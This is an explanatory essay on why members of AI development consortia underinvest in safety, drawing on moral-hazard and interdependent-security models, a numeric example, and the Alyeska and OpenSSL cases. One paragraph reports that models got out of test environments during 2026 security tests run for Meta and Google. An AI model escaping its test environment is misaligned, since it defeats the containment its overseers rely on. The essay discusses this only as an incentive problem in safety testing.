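# Safety underinvestment in shared AI development consortia, and the effect of collective backstops

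## How AI firms share work, losses and rescue arrangements

An AI consortium is a group of separate firms that jointly develop or deploy an AI system, run common safety work, or agree to share losses. Each member decides how much to spend on safety. Safety spending is whatever a member pays to make harm less likely or less severe, through research, testing, monitoring and security. It also includes the revenue a member gives up by delaying a release. A member underinvests in safety when it spends less than it would if it bore all the harm its choice can cause. Economists know this problem from insurance and accident law, and it has long existed among banks, shipowners and nuclear plant operators.

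When a consortium member's choice causes harm, that member rarely bears all of it. Outsiders suffer some of the harm without compensation, and the rest may fall on the other members, a common fund or the taxpayer. Any arrangement that shifts a member's unpaid losses onto these parties is a collective backstop. Backstops compensate victims and can keep one bad accident from bringing down a whole industry. But it is hard to provide that compensation without weakening prevention, because a firm that expects others to pay part of its losses has less reason to prevent accidents.

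No known study measures safety spending inside an AI consortium. Economic theory offers predictions, which can be checked against evidence from industries that have pooled losses for decades. The AI-specific sources are proposals and firms' own descriptions of their joint projects. Most of these descriptions are press releases and annual reports, which detail what each firm contributes but give little information about who pays if something goes wrong.

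### Four forms of consortium

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2025) sorts collaborations between AI companies by activity: joint safety testing, incident sharing, exchange of methods, pooled computing power, jointly built models for evaluating safety, agreed pauses and technical standards. That suits his aim of finding where competition law gets in the way. It is less helpful for predicting safety spending, because two groups can do the same work together and divide the losses in opposite ways. To predict spending, it is more useful to sort collaborations by who decides on safety and who pays for harm.

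| Form | Who decides on safety | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly built model or joint venture | Each member for the part it supplies, often with a lead firm that controls release | The members, the firm that deploys the model, or the victims, depending on contract and law |
| Common safety work or testing | Each member for its own models; the group only for the common projects | The member whose model caused the harm, as far as the law makes it pay |
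| Shared software components | The maintainers of the component, then every firm that builds on it | Mostly the deploying firm or the victims, where the maintainers disclaim liability |
| Pool that only shares losses | Each member alone | The responsible member up to an agreed amount, then the pool |

The Nemotron Coalition, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched on 16 March 2026, is a current example of joint model development. NVIDIA (2026) named eight founding partners: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral AI, a French developer, agreed to build the base model with NVIDIA, which provides the cloud service for training it. The other members contribute data, evaluations and expertise to post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promised performance requirements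 and evaluation datasets. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, promised to evaluate the models' capabilities and let developers observe what the agents do. NVIDIA plans to release the result openly so that any developer can adapt it.

Many parties make safety decisions in such a project. A firm that supplies training data decides how carefully to screen it, a firm that supplies evaluations decides what to test for, and developers who later adapt the open model make their own choices. NVIDIA seems to make the final decision on release, since the legal notice under its announcement leaves the development and timing of product features to its sole discretion. But that language is boilerplate and reveals little about how the members would settle a disagreement over safety. The same notice frees NVIDIA from liability for late or missing products. The announcement contains no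 terms on harm that the model might do to third parties, and if the members have divided that risk among themselves, they have done so in private contracts.

The group had grown by December 2026. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that cybersecurity firms had joined and that the first model of the new family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027, built with the members' data and expertise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* lists partners including Baseten, H Company, NAVER and Nous Research, none of which belonged to the original eight. Tom's Hardware was sceptical that the partners are really co-authors, and read the coalition more as a way for NVIDIA to build momentum behind open models that run on its hardware. If that reading is right, NVIDIA makes most of the safety choices that matter and the partners mainly contribute data and their names. This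 affects spending because a lead firm that decides nearly everything can rely only on its own testing, whereas real co-authors can each assume that another member has checked.

American law uses the term "joint venture" for much more than a company that several firms own together. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act the term covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so two companies that only test each other's models could qualify. Courts weigh the benefits of a qualifying venture against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright, and a successful plaintiff recovers actual damages rather than three times that amount. The protections Felstead describes apply to antitrust claims and don't determine who compensates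 the victims of an accident.

Rivals can also commit in advance to become partners. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead doubts that OpenAI will ever carry out the promise, because the charter defines neither a safety-conscious project nor closeness to the goal. The promise is also incomplete as a rescue arrangement, because it covers work but not who would pay for an accident once the two projects had merged.

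#### Common safety work

Firms that run joint safety work keep their products separate. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on its board. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum also publishes guidance, most recently a framework for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), on which it invited public comment until 21 December 2026.

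The sums are small. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, so the six member firms contributed at most $500,000 each on average in 2025. For scale, Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired a single engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. The Forum's budget measures what its members have been willing to spend through a shared body, not their total spending on safety, since they do most of that work in-house.

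The AI Safety Fund, which operates alongside the Forum, began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals $12 million, according to the annual report. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research, and made it available to safety teams, regulators and academics. The Forum took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it would close. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent research problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

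The AI Safety Fund pays researchers before an accident happens. It is not a backstop, because it does not compensate victims and a Forum member whose model causes harm cannot claim on it to cover losses. Its incentive problem is free-riding, since a firm that paid nothing towards SecureBio's test can use the test as freely as a firm that paid a great deal.

Companies also test one another's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation that focused on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept unreleased models out, though the companies have not confirmed this. That fear is a greater obstacle to agreements to delay. If several developers agreed to pause whenever one of them found a dangerous capability, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence that the cooperative research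 law expressly excludes from its protection. Developers can therefore share a test with modest legal risk, but a shared pause could expose them to litigation, even though it might do more for safety in some cases.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026, may ease that worry. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes four voluntary commitments: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, outside assessment, and a board committee that receives the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that companies would need a narrow government waiver before they could hold such discussions, and plaintiffs have already sued four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement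 of their products. Whether the Accord works as a waiver is unsettled. Under its text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and none of the four commitments creates a common fund or divides a loss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports a plan that would add to this shared safety work.

#### Shared components and shared losses

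Shared software components tie firms together more loosely. NVIDIA publishes the trained weights, data, training recipe and evaluation tools for its Nemotron 3 models under an open licence, OpenMDW 1.1, so any company can build a product on them. In the coalition's launch announcement, the chief executive of LangChain claimed that developers download LangChain's frameworks more than 100 million times a month. Only the firms that jointly maintain a component form a consortium in any useful sense, but a flaw in the component also reaches firms that just download it.

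Maintainers of open software commonly disclaim liability for flaws in it. Apache 2.0, one of two licences that NVIDIA lists for its robotics and biology models, provides the work "as is" and excludes contributors' liability for most kinds of damage. So the maintainer's safety choices affect thousands of products, but the maintainer bears little of the loss if those choices are bad. The deploying firm is more exposed to claims and can do its own testing, but it may know far less about how the component was developed. Publishing the data and evaluation tools at least lets the deploying firm check the component.

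In a pool that only shares losses, each member builds and runs its own systems and makes its own safety decisions. When a member causes an accident, it pays an agreed amount, called the retention, and the others cover some or all of the rest. Shipowners have insured one another this way since the nineteenth century. Few AI firms, if any, yet pool liability by contract. There is no AI example from 2025 or 2026 to compare with the Nemotron Coalition or the Forum, only proposals, including several for a mutual, an insurer that the insured AI firms would own.

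### Externality, moral hazard and the share of loss borne

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on someone who had no part in it. Suppose a developer skips a round of security testing and a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients bear the cost unless a court orders the developer to pay. A firm therefore underinvests in safety even outside a consortium if the law leaves part of the harm with the victims.

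Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay part of the loss. The payer may be an insurer, a fund, the other members or a government that people expect to step in. Even a manager acting in good faith, when choosing between another month of testing and a launch date, will compare the cost of the month with the losses the company would face, and a backstop makes those losses smaller. The effect would vanish if the payer could see exactly how careful the firm was and charge it accordingly, but in practice payers see only part of this at best.

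Free-riding overlaps with moral hazard but is broader. A firm free-rides when it spends less on safety because others share the cost of its accidents, or because others' spending also protects it, as when a rival pays for a safety test.

Externality and moral hazard both depend on the share of loss borne, written θ (theta), the fraction of the total harm that falls on the member that decides the safety spending. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm, of which this member pays $2 billion, the other members pay $5 billion, and victims bear the remaining $3 billion without compensation. The responsible member's θ is 0.2. If the other members agree to compensate the victims in full, they pay $8 billion instead of $5 billion, but θ is still 0.2 and the responsible member has the same incentive to be careful. A backstop weakens that incentive only when it covers losses the responsible member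 would otherwise have paid.

Felstead argues that collaboration also has the opposite effect, because it gives each developer a stake in the others' commitment to safety, and so a reason to uphold high standards and discourage recklessness. This is plausible where members would suffer from each other's accidents, but only if they can see what the others do and act on it. Disliking a partner's carelessness does not by itself change that partner's θ.

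### A five-member example

A small model makes it possible to compare different arrangements. Its numbers are invented and estimate nothing about any real company.

Five members build an AI system, and each runs one part of it. An accident in any one part causes a loss L of $10 billion, counting harm to outsiders as well as to the members. The yearly probability of an accident in a part depends on the safety spending x, in millions of dollars a year, of the member that runs it:

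p(x) = 0.05 · exp(−x/50)

With no spending, the probability is 5% a year. Each further $50 million cuts it to about 37% of its previous level, so early spending reduces it far more than later spending. Safety work plausibly has diminishing returns like these, though the exact curve was chosen for convenience.

A member that bears the share θ of the loss chooses x to make its own expected cost as small as possible:

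x + θ · p(x) · L

Since L is 10,000 in millions of dollars, the second term equals 500 · θ · exp(−x/50). Spending one more million lowers it by 10 · θ · exp(−x/50) million. The member keeps spending as long as the extra million saves it more than a million, and stops where the two are equal, at

x = 50 · ln(10θ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 10θ is 1 or less, even the first million saves the member no more than it costs, and the member spends nothing.

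In the benchmark case, θ = 1 and the member bears all the harm its part can cause. The formula then gives x = 50 · ln(10), or about $115 million. The table compares that choice with some others.

| Safety spending ($ million) | Yearly accident probability | Expected loss ($ million) | Total expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 184 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.68% | 68 | 168 |
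| 115 | 0.50% | 50 | 165 |
| 150 | 0.25% | 25 | 175 |
| 200 | 0.09% | 9 | 209 |

A member that spends $115 million on safety has a 0.5% chance of an accident and a total expected cost of $165 million, the lowest possible. If all five members spend that much and accidents in different parts of the system are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 2.5% a year, compared with roughly 23% if none spends anything.

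In this example, a member underinvests if it spends less than $115 million on safety. A member that spends $60 million has underinvested even if it has no accident that year. Spending $115 million does not remove all risk, so a member can also have an accident without having underinvested. A larger possible loss raises the benchmark, but less than proportionally. If the loss were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the same calculation would give about $230 million.

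The model simplifies by assuming that a member can pay $10 billion, that it weighs a small chance of a huge loss purely by its average cost, and that its spending affects only its own part. The last assumption fits quite well for a pool that only shares losses. It fits badly for a jointly built AI model, because poor choices in the base model that Mistral AI and NVIDIA build would affect everything the other members add.

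Whether a consortium lowers safety spending also depends on what it is compared with. The benchmark describes a firm that bears every cost of its own accidents, and no AI developer is clearly in that position today. Felstead argues that competing developers risk a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety work for fear that its rivals will release first. If he is right, firms outside any consortium may already spend well below the benchmark. A consortium could then raise its members' safety spending above what they would spend as rivals and still leave each of them short of $115 million.

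## Free-riding on common safety work

A safety test, such as the one SecureBio built with the AI Safety Fund's money, is expensive to build but costs almost nothing to copy. Research on safeguards also spreads easily, because researchers publish, change employers and reuse one another's methods. Economists call such things public goods because one firm's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and firms that did not pay are hard to exclude. Firms that paid for safety work often don't want to exclude the others, since a rival without a good test is more likely to cause an accident.

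Incident data has the additional problem that a firm reporting a near miss warns every other member, but it alone runs the risk that a customer, regulator or plaintiff will use the report against it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, each member still decides how hard to look for vulnerabilities.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats safety research as a public good and recommends adding public money to what developers contribute. The problem he describes would remain even if every developer paid for all the harm its own models caused (θ = 1), because each would still ignore the accidents that the research prevents at rivals. For example, a $10 million project that would save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses is worth $20 million to the group, but no developer would pay for it alone.

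### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How much members free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) uses city walls to illustrate three cases for computer systems that several people maintain. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when builders all strengthen one wall. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest contribution, because attackers go for the lowest stretch of the wall. Under best shot, it depends on the largest contribution, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

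In the model, member i receives a value v if the system works and pays c for each unit of its effort x. P(F) is the probability that the system works, where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the members' efforts. Member i's expected payoff is

P(F) · v − c · x

When safety depends on the members' total effort, each member wants that total to rise until one more unit adds only as much to the member's expected value as it costs. Each member therefore contributes only the difference between the total it wants and what the others supply. The member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest total, and once it has supplied that total, the others already have more safety than they would have chosen, so they contribute nothing. Free-riding is this extreme because each unit of effort costs the same. If each additional unit cost a member more than the last, several members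 might contribute.

The total is still too low, because the paying member ignores what the others gain. On the curve from the five-member example, five equal members that each bore a fifth of a shared loss would together spend about $35 million a year, when $115 million would be best. The firm with the most at stake may also end up paying for the work even when another member could do it for less.

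When safety depends on the least careful member (the weakest-link case), no member gains by doing more than that one. Each matches the lowest effort, up to its own limit, so many outcomes are stable, including one where nobody does anything. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the best outcome the group can sustain. Varian finds that identical members can reach the optimum at any group size. When costs differ, a larger group is less reliable, because it is more likely to include a member for which safety is very expensive. If safety instead depends on the members' total effort, adding members makes the group more reliable, since one of them is more likely to be able to provide safety cheaply.

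In the best-shot case, where safety depends on the largest single contribution, one member pays for the work and the rest copy it. Varian assumes the payer is the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. But if two members value the work about equally, either could end up paying, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

| Case | Who spends | AI task that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
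| Total effort | The member with the highest benefit relative to cost | Collecting incident reports or searching for jailbreaks |
| Weakest link | Every member, at the level of the least motivated | Protecting a model from theft when each member holds a copy |
| Best shot | One member | Inventing a test or safeguard that the others can copy |

Deciding which case an AI task fits is a matter of judgement, and many tasks mix the cases. For example, one good inventor is enough to produce a test, but the test prevents accidents only at firms that run it and act on the result.

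The order in which members commit also matters. Under total effort, a member that moves first can contribute nothing and leave the work to others. Varian shows that safety is then never higher than when everyone decides at once, and is sometimes lower. Under weakest link, moving in turn helps because the first member knows that the next will match it up to a point, so the group avoids outcomes where everyone does little. A developer that visibly protects its copy of a shared model could therefore lead its partners to protect theirs, while a large early donation to a research fund could persuade them that they need not give.

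### How one careless member lowers the return on another's care

Firms that run separate systems can also endanger one another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with airlines that can screen the bags their own passengers check in but don't have time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. An airline that doesn't screen has probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and probability q of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs c per trip and removes all danger from the airline's own bags. An explosion costs the airline L.

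Their numerical example sets p at 0.2, q at 0.1, L at 1,000 and c at 185. The probabilities are unrealistically high for air travel, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table gives each firm's expected cost, with firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| Firm 1 does not invest | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If firm 2 invests, firm 1 does better to invest too, because screening costs it 185 and not screening carries an expected loss of 200. If firm 2 does not invest, firm 1 does better not to invest either, because its cost is 285 with screening and 280 without. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone when both invest or when neither does. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria.

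Firm 1's return on screening falls when firm 2 is careless, because a tenth of the disasters that firm 1's screening prevents would have happened anyway through firm 2's bags. Screening saves firm 1 an expected 200 when firm 2 is careful but only 180 when firm 2 is careless, which is less than screening costs.

The problem changes with the cost of the safeguard. Below 180, each firm invests regardless of what the other does. Between 180 and 200, each will invest if it trusts the other to do so. Between 200 and 280, neither will invest, even though both would be better off if both did, because each can save money by dropping out. A credible announcement by one firm that it will invest solves the problem between 180 and 200 but has no effect above 200.

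The damage also depends on how far one member's failure can spread. A bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane, so adding airlines hardly changes the result. With ten airlines, the cost below which each invests regardless of what the others do is still 180.9. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Using the same numbers in Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, that threshold falls to about 77 for ten computers, and it approaches zero as the network grows. Shared AI components are more like the computer network, since a flaw in one can reach every product built on it.

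Firms that share a service may also assume that somebody else has checked it. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, describe how this happened before the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. By their account, terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta with an airline that had minimal security, and staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect it because they assumed that the airport of origin had.

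Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models, ran tests for both Meta and Google in 2026 in which models got out of the test environment. Each client had a reason to check the arrangements for its own test, because it would suffer if its model got out. It had less reason to pay for a thorough review of Irregular's methods, since that would also have protected the other client for free. Each might also have taken the other's use of Irregular as a sign that the methods were sound. Irregular had the broadest interest in checking, because it could lose all its clients after a failure, but it would have been reviewing its own work. Establishing whether either client actually relied on the other would require internal records, but the incentive problem is clear without them. The clients could reduce it by splitting the cost of one independent review.

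### When a few members can tip the rest

In some groups, changing the behaviour of one or two members is enough. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines, each of which loses 1,000 in an explosion. Airlines 1 and 2 can each screen their bags for 85, and airline 3 can do so for 200. Airline 3 is the most dangerous partner, with a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others.

If nobody invests, screening is worth only 63 each to airlines 1 and 2, so neither will pay the 85 it costs. Once airline 3 invests, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, whatever the other does, so both invest. The expected cost falls from 433 to 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3.

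Airline 3 may hesitate to invest because it can't be sure the others will follow. If it invested alone, it would be 38 worse off than if it did nothing. Airlines 1 and 2 could pay it that sum and still gain a great deal. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under their assumptions, the cheapest group to subsidise is also the smallest group that tips the others into investing, and it consists of the members that endanger the rest most. So a consortium with a limited safety budget might do better to spend it on its most dangerous member than to divide it equally among all members.

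Tipping would work for AI only if a second accident added less harm than the first. That could be true of a jointly built model that the members would have to withdraw after any serious accident, since they can lose that business only once. It is less plausible for harm to outsiders. If two members' systems disable two different hospitals, the second hospital's patients suffer as much as they would have if the first had been unaffected. In the theoretical model, if the losses from each accident are simply added together, one member's carelessness doesn't reduce the value of another's precautions, so making the first member careful doesn't lead the others to follow.

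With shared research, by contrast, one firm's discoveries help the others, so each new investor gives the remaining firms a better chance of getting the result for free. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that tipping is impossible in this case. Persuading two developers to fund a common research programme might make a third less willing to contribute. Evidence that firms copy one another's security practices is therefore weak evidence that they would join one another in funding research.

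### An experiment on shared risk

In these models, firms work out their expected costs exactly. In *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) tested what people actually do. They anonymously paired 520 subjects, mostly undergraduates, for ten-round games. In each round, both players decided whether to pay 12 talers, an invented currency, for protection. The computer assigned new partners after each game. At the end of a session, one randomly chosen pair received its winnings from one game in real money.

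In one version, losses were certain. If one player went without protection, each lost 10 talers, and if neither had protection, each lost 16. Protection cost 12 talers, so a player always saved money by not paying. It lost 10 talers instead of 12 if the partner paid, and 16 instead of 22 if the partner did not. But both players did better if both paid than if neither did. In the other versions, losses occurred with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%, and the researchers made rarer losses larger so that the average stayed about the same. Some players learned after each round what their partner had done, while others saw only the resulting losses and could sometimes work out their partner's choice.

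| Chance of a loss without protection | Decisions to invest when players learned the partner's choice | Decisions to invest when they saw only losses |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 57% | Not tested |
| 60% | 38% | 46% |
| 40% | 27% | 34% |
| 20% | 25% | 26% |

People who cared only about their own winnings, and expected their partners to do the same, would never have invested. Yet players invested in 57% of decisions when losses were certain, which shows that people can sustain a good deal of cooperation. The investment rate fell by more than half when the chance of a loss was one in five, although the average stakes had barely changed. One reason seems to be that players learned from accidents. After going without protection, they were more likely to invest in the next round if they had suffered a loss than if they had avoided one.

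Telling players about their partners' choices changed how they responded. When losses were uncertain, a player who learned that the partner had invested had about 2.4 times the odds of investing in the next round. Players who had to infer the partner's choice from losses hardly reacted to it. Informed players could retaliate against a partner who had not invested as well as reward one who had, and overall they invested no more often than the others. Across the versions with uncertain losses, they invested 31% of the time, against 35% for uninformed players, a difference that could be due to chance.

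The participants were students playing for modest sums, and a company with engineers and a board may respond differently to rare risks. The experiment also covered only cases where refusing to invest is always cheaper, so it can't show whether a few careful firms would lead the others to invest. The result about rare losses is the most worrying one for AI consortia, because catastrophic accidents should be far rarer than one in five and members would get few chances to learn from them.

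### Alyeska and OpenSSL

Oil companies that shipped crude from Alaska jointly owned the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the pipeline and prepared the oil spill plans for the port of Valdez. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil, which reached more than 1,200 miles of coastline. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) found that the accident caught everyone unprepared and that the early response was chaotic. Robert LeResche, who led the state's inquiry, blamed Exxon Shipping's management for the accident itself. He also called Alyeska's response a failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

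A shared response team invites free-riding. One well-equipped team could serve every tanker, so it made sense for the owners to share it. But each owner had to help pay for the team every year, while whoever caused a large spill would pay most of the bill for it. An owner that expected its own ships to be safe had little reason to ask for a bigger team.

Some direct evidence suggests that the owners wanted to limit what they provided together. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described a telex under which Alyeska would respond immediately only in Valdez Arm and Valdez Narrows, the waters nearest the port. In the rest of Prince William Sound, it would use only dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, and leave anything more to the company responsible for the spill. Alyeska said the telex was part of discussions about future plans and did not describe the plan in force. Even if that is right,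 the discussions were about how much of the work to share and how much to leave to the spiller.

Free-riding was probably not the only cause. Tankers had made more than 8,700 safe trips in 12 years, and *EVOS A Report to the President* concluded that this record had made Exxon, Alyeska, the state and the federal government complacent. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission's chairman, Walter Parker, put more weight on poor enforcement. Early rules required tankers to slow down for ice, and state oversight worked for two years, until the oil industry went to court and stopped Alaska from enforcing the rules. After that, he wrote, shippers ignored the rules to save time and the Coast Guard stopped enforcing them. A single company with its own response team could also have become complacent in these conditions. The case shows that a jointly owned safety service can deteriorate without its owners stepping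 in, but not how much of the deterioration came from joint ownership.

OpenSSL is a closer parallel to shared AI components. It is free software that encrypts a large part of web traffic, and some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Steve Marquess, who managed its foundation's finances, wrote in April 2014 that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and that only one person worked on the software full time. The foundation earned more from contracts, but never over $1 million a year.

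In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected open software. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other large firms each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the initiative soon agreed to fund two full-time OpenSSL developers. These sums were trivial for the firms, so cost can't explain why they had not paid earlier. Each could use the software without contributing, and before Heartbleed, few of their managers had a reason to ask who maintained it.

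A lack of money may not have caused Heartbleed, the flaw in OpenSSL. Apple had ample funds, yet in February 2014 it had to fix a serious error in its own encryption software. More reviewers would have improved OpenSSL's chances of catching Heartbleed, but they might still have missed it. There is stronger evidence that fierce competitors can jointly fund safety work very quickly once an accident has shown all of them that they depend on it.

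### Models of AI safety investment

Two recent models apply this kind of reasoning to AI, and their conclusions about competition seem to conflict. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. For instance, a travel agency might use the language model as a chatbot and lose customers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the firms bear all the accident costs. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer language model is worth more to the firms and the provider can charge them higher fees.

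The provider moves first and chooses an amount n of safety training data. It then bargains over fees with each firm separately. Each firm can add safety data k of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's total protection is

k + n^ρ

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task. Accident costs fall as this total rises, but at a diminishing rate. Each firm has a target level of protection and adds only what the provider has left undone. More safety work by the provider therefore leads firms to do less, much as in Varian's total-effort case, though total protection never falls as a result.

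The provider may invest too little because it pays for safety before it knows what fees it will get, and then has to split the gain with its customers. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, keeps half of the gain from each deal, and has ρ = 0.5. As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will use a quarter as much training data as would maximise the industry's total profit. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate one at a time.

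Competing customers, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise total industry profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. But industry profit leaves out harm to the public, so a firm can still spend less than it would if it bore all the harm its choice can cause. Tsoy also limits the model to routine errors and excludes catastrophic risks. More intense competition can reduce total safety investment by cutting into the profits that fund it.

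The Nemotron Coalition would lack the main incentive for providers in Tsoy's model, because NVIDIA gives the coalition's models away under an open licence and can't recover the cost of safety work through access fees. Safer models may still help NVIDIA's hardware sales or reputation. Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future research.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of a race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, firms expect an enormous reward for finishing first, and an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

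Firms in this model may keep racing even when they expect artificial general intelligence to do more harm than good. Each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, the others slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Extra resources can also improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on both safety and speed.

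The models give different results about competition because they differ on who bears the harm from accidents. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the losses from their own routine failures, so safety helps them compete. In the Chicago model, the winner takes the reward but everyone suffers the catastrophe, so safety slows a firm down and mostly protects others. Both could apply to the same company. A developer might work hard to stop its chatbot from making false refund promises while spending too little on preventing a disaster that would hurt its competitors as much as itself. Neither model has been tested against actual safety budgets.

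### Do firms share safety work to protect the industry's reputation?

Free-riding may be less of a problem than these models suggest. An accident at one AI company could frighten customers and lead to strict regulation for the whole industry. Each company would then have a selfish reason to make its rivals safer by giving away tests, warning others about vulnerabilities and helping careless competitors improve.

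Evidence from the oil industry gives some support for the first step. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Alaska Oil Spill Commission recorded protests and criminal indictments, with public anger directed at Alyeska and "Big Oil" as well as Exxon. But the companies had shared this risk to their reputation throughout the 1980s, and the response service was still not ready. Support for OpenSSL also came after the damage. These are only two cases, and both are well known because something went wrong. Industries where concern for a shared reputation prevented accidents would attract less attention.

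By the same theory, a shared reputation helps only up to a point, because protecting it is itself a public good. If an accident would cost each of five firms $1 billion in lost business, a firm deciding on its own safety spending counts its own $1 billion and ignores the $4 billion the others would lose. It spends more than it would if its reputation were not at risk, but less than the group would want. The Chicago model is an extreme case, in which firms race even though a catastrophe would hurt all of them.

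Firms' safety incentives also depend on whom customers blame for accidents. If customers blame only the company responsible, its rivals may gain business, so each firm has a reason to be safe but little reason to help the others. If customers blame the whole industry, firms have more reason to help one another, but a careful firm gets less credit for its own record. Concern for reputation is therefore most likely to encourage sharing that takes little effort and doesn't give away a competitive advantage, such as warning others about a newly discovered jailbreak. It can also justify paying for the most dangerous member's precautions, as in the three-airline example.

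The Frontier Model Forum fits this prediction, since its members share information readily but give it very little money. Its budget leaves out staff time and other in-kind help, so it understates how much they cooperate. Still, these companies could easily afford to put far more money into common research, and they would likely do so if fear for the industry's reputation were enough to overcome free-riding.

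## Shared liability and members that cannot pay

Liability, like concern for reputation, gives firms a reason to spend on safety. After an accident, the law and the members' contracts with each other determine who pays, and a member that expects a large bill will spend more on safety to avoid it. How much more depends on how the members divide the bill and whether each can pay its share.

### Ways to divide a loss

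In the five-member example, an accident in one member's part causes $10 billion of harm. Assume for now that every member can pay what it owes and that the victims recover all their losses.

If the members split every loss equally, each pays $2 billion after an accident, whether its own or a partner's. The share of loss borne, θ, is 0.2. A member then spends $35 million a year on safety and has a 2.5% yearly chance of an accident, five times the benchmark.

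If the members divide losses by fault, the responsible member pays the full $10 billion. That restores θ = 1, but only if someone can prove whose mistake caused the accident. If the members can prove it half the time and split the loss equally otherwise, the responsible member pays $6 billion on average, so θ is 0.6 and that member spends about $90 million on safety. Fault could be especially hard to prove for a jointly built AI model, because a harmful output might come from one member's training data, another's weak evaluation or a third's later changes.

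Under joint and several liability, a victim may collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. The rule at first applied mainly to joint ventures and parties acting in concert, and only later to independent firms, according to *Joint and Several Liability for Toxic Torts* (Rosenberg, 1987). Consortia therefore resemble the cases the rule was made for. But many US states have abolished or restricted the rule, for example by limiting it to defendants above a certain percentage of liability (Justia, *Injury and Accident Law*).

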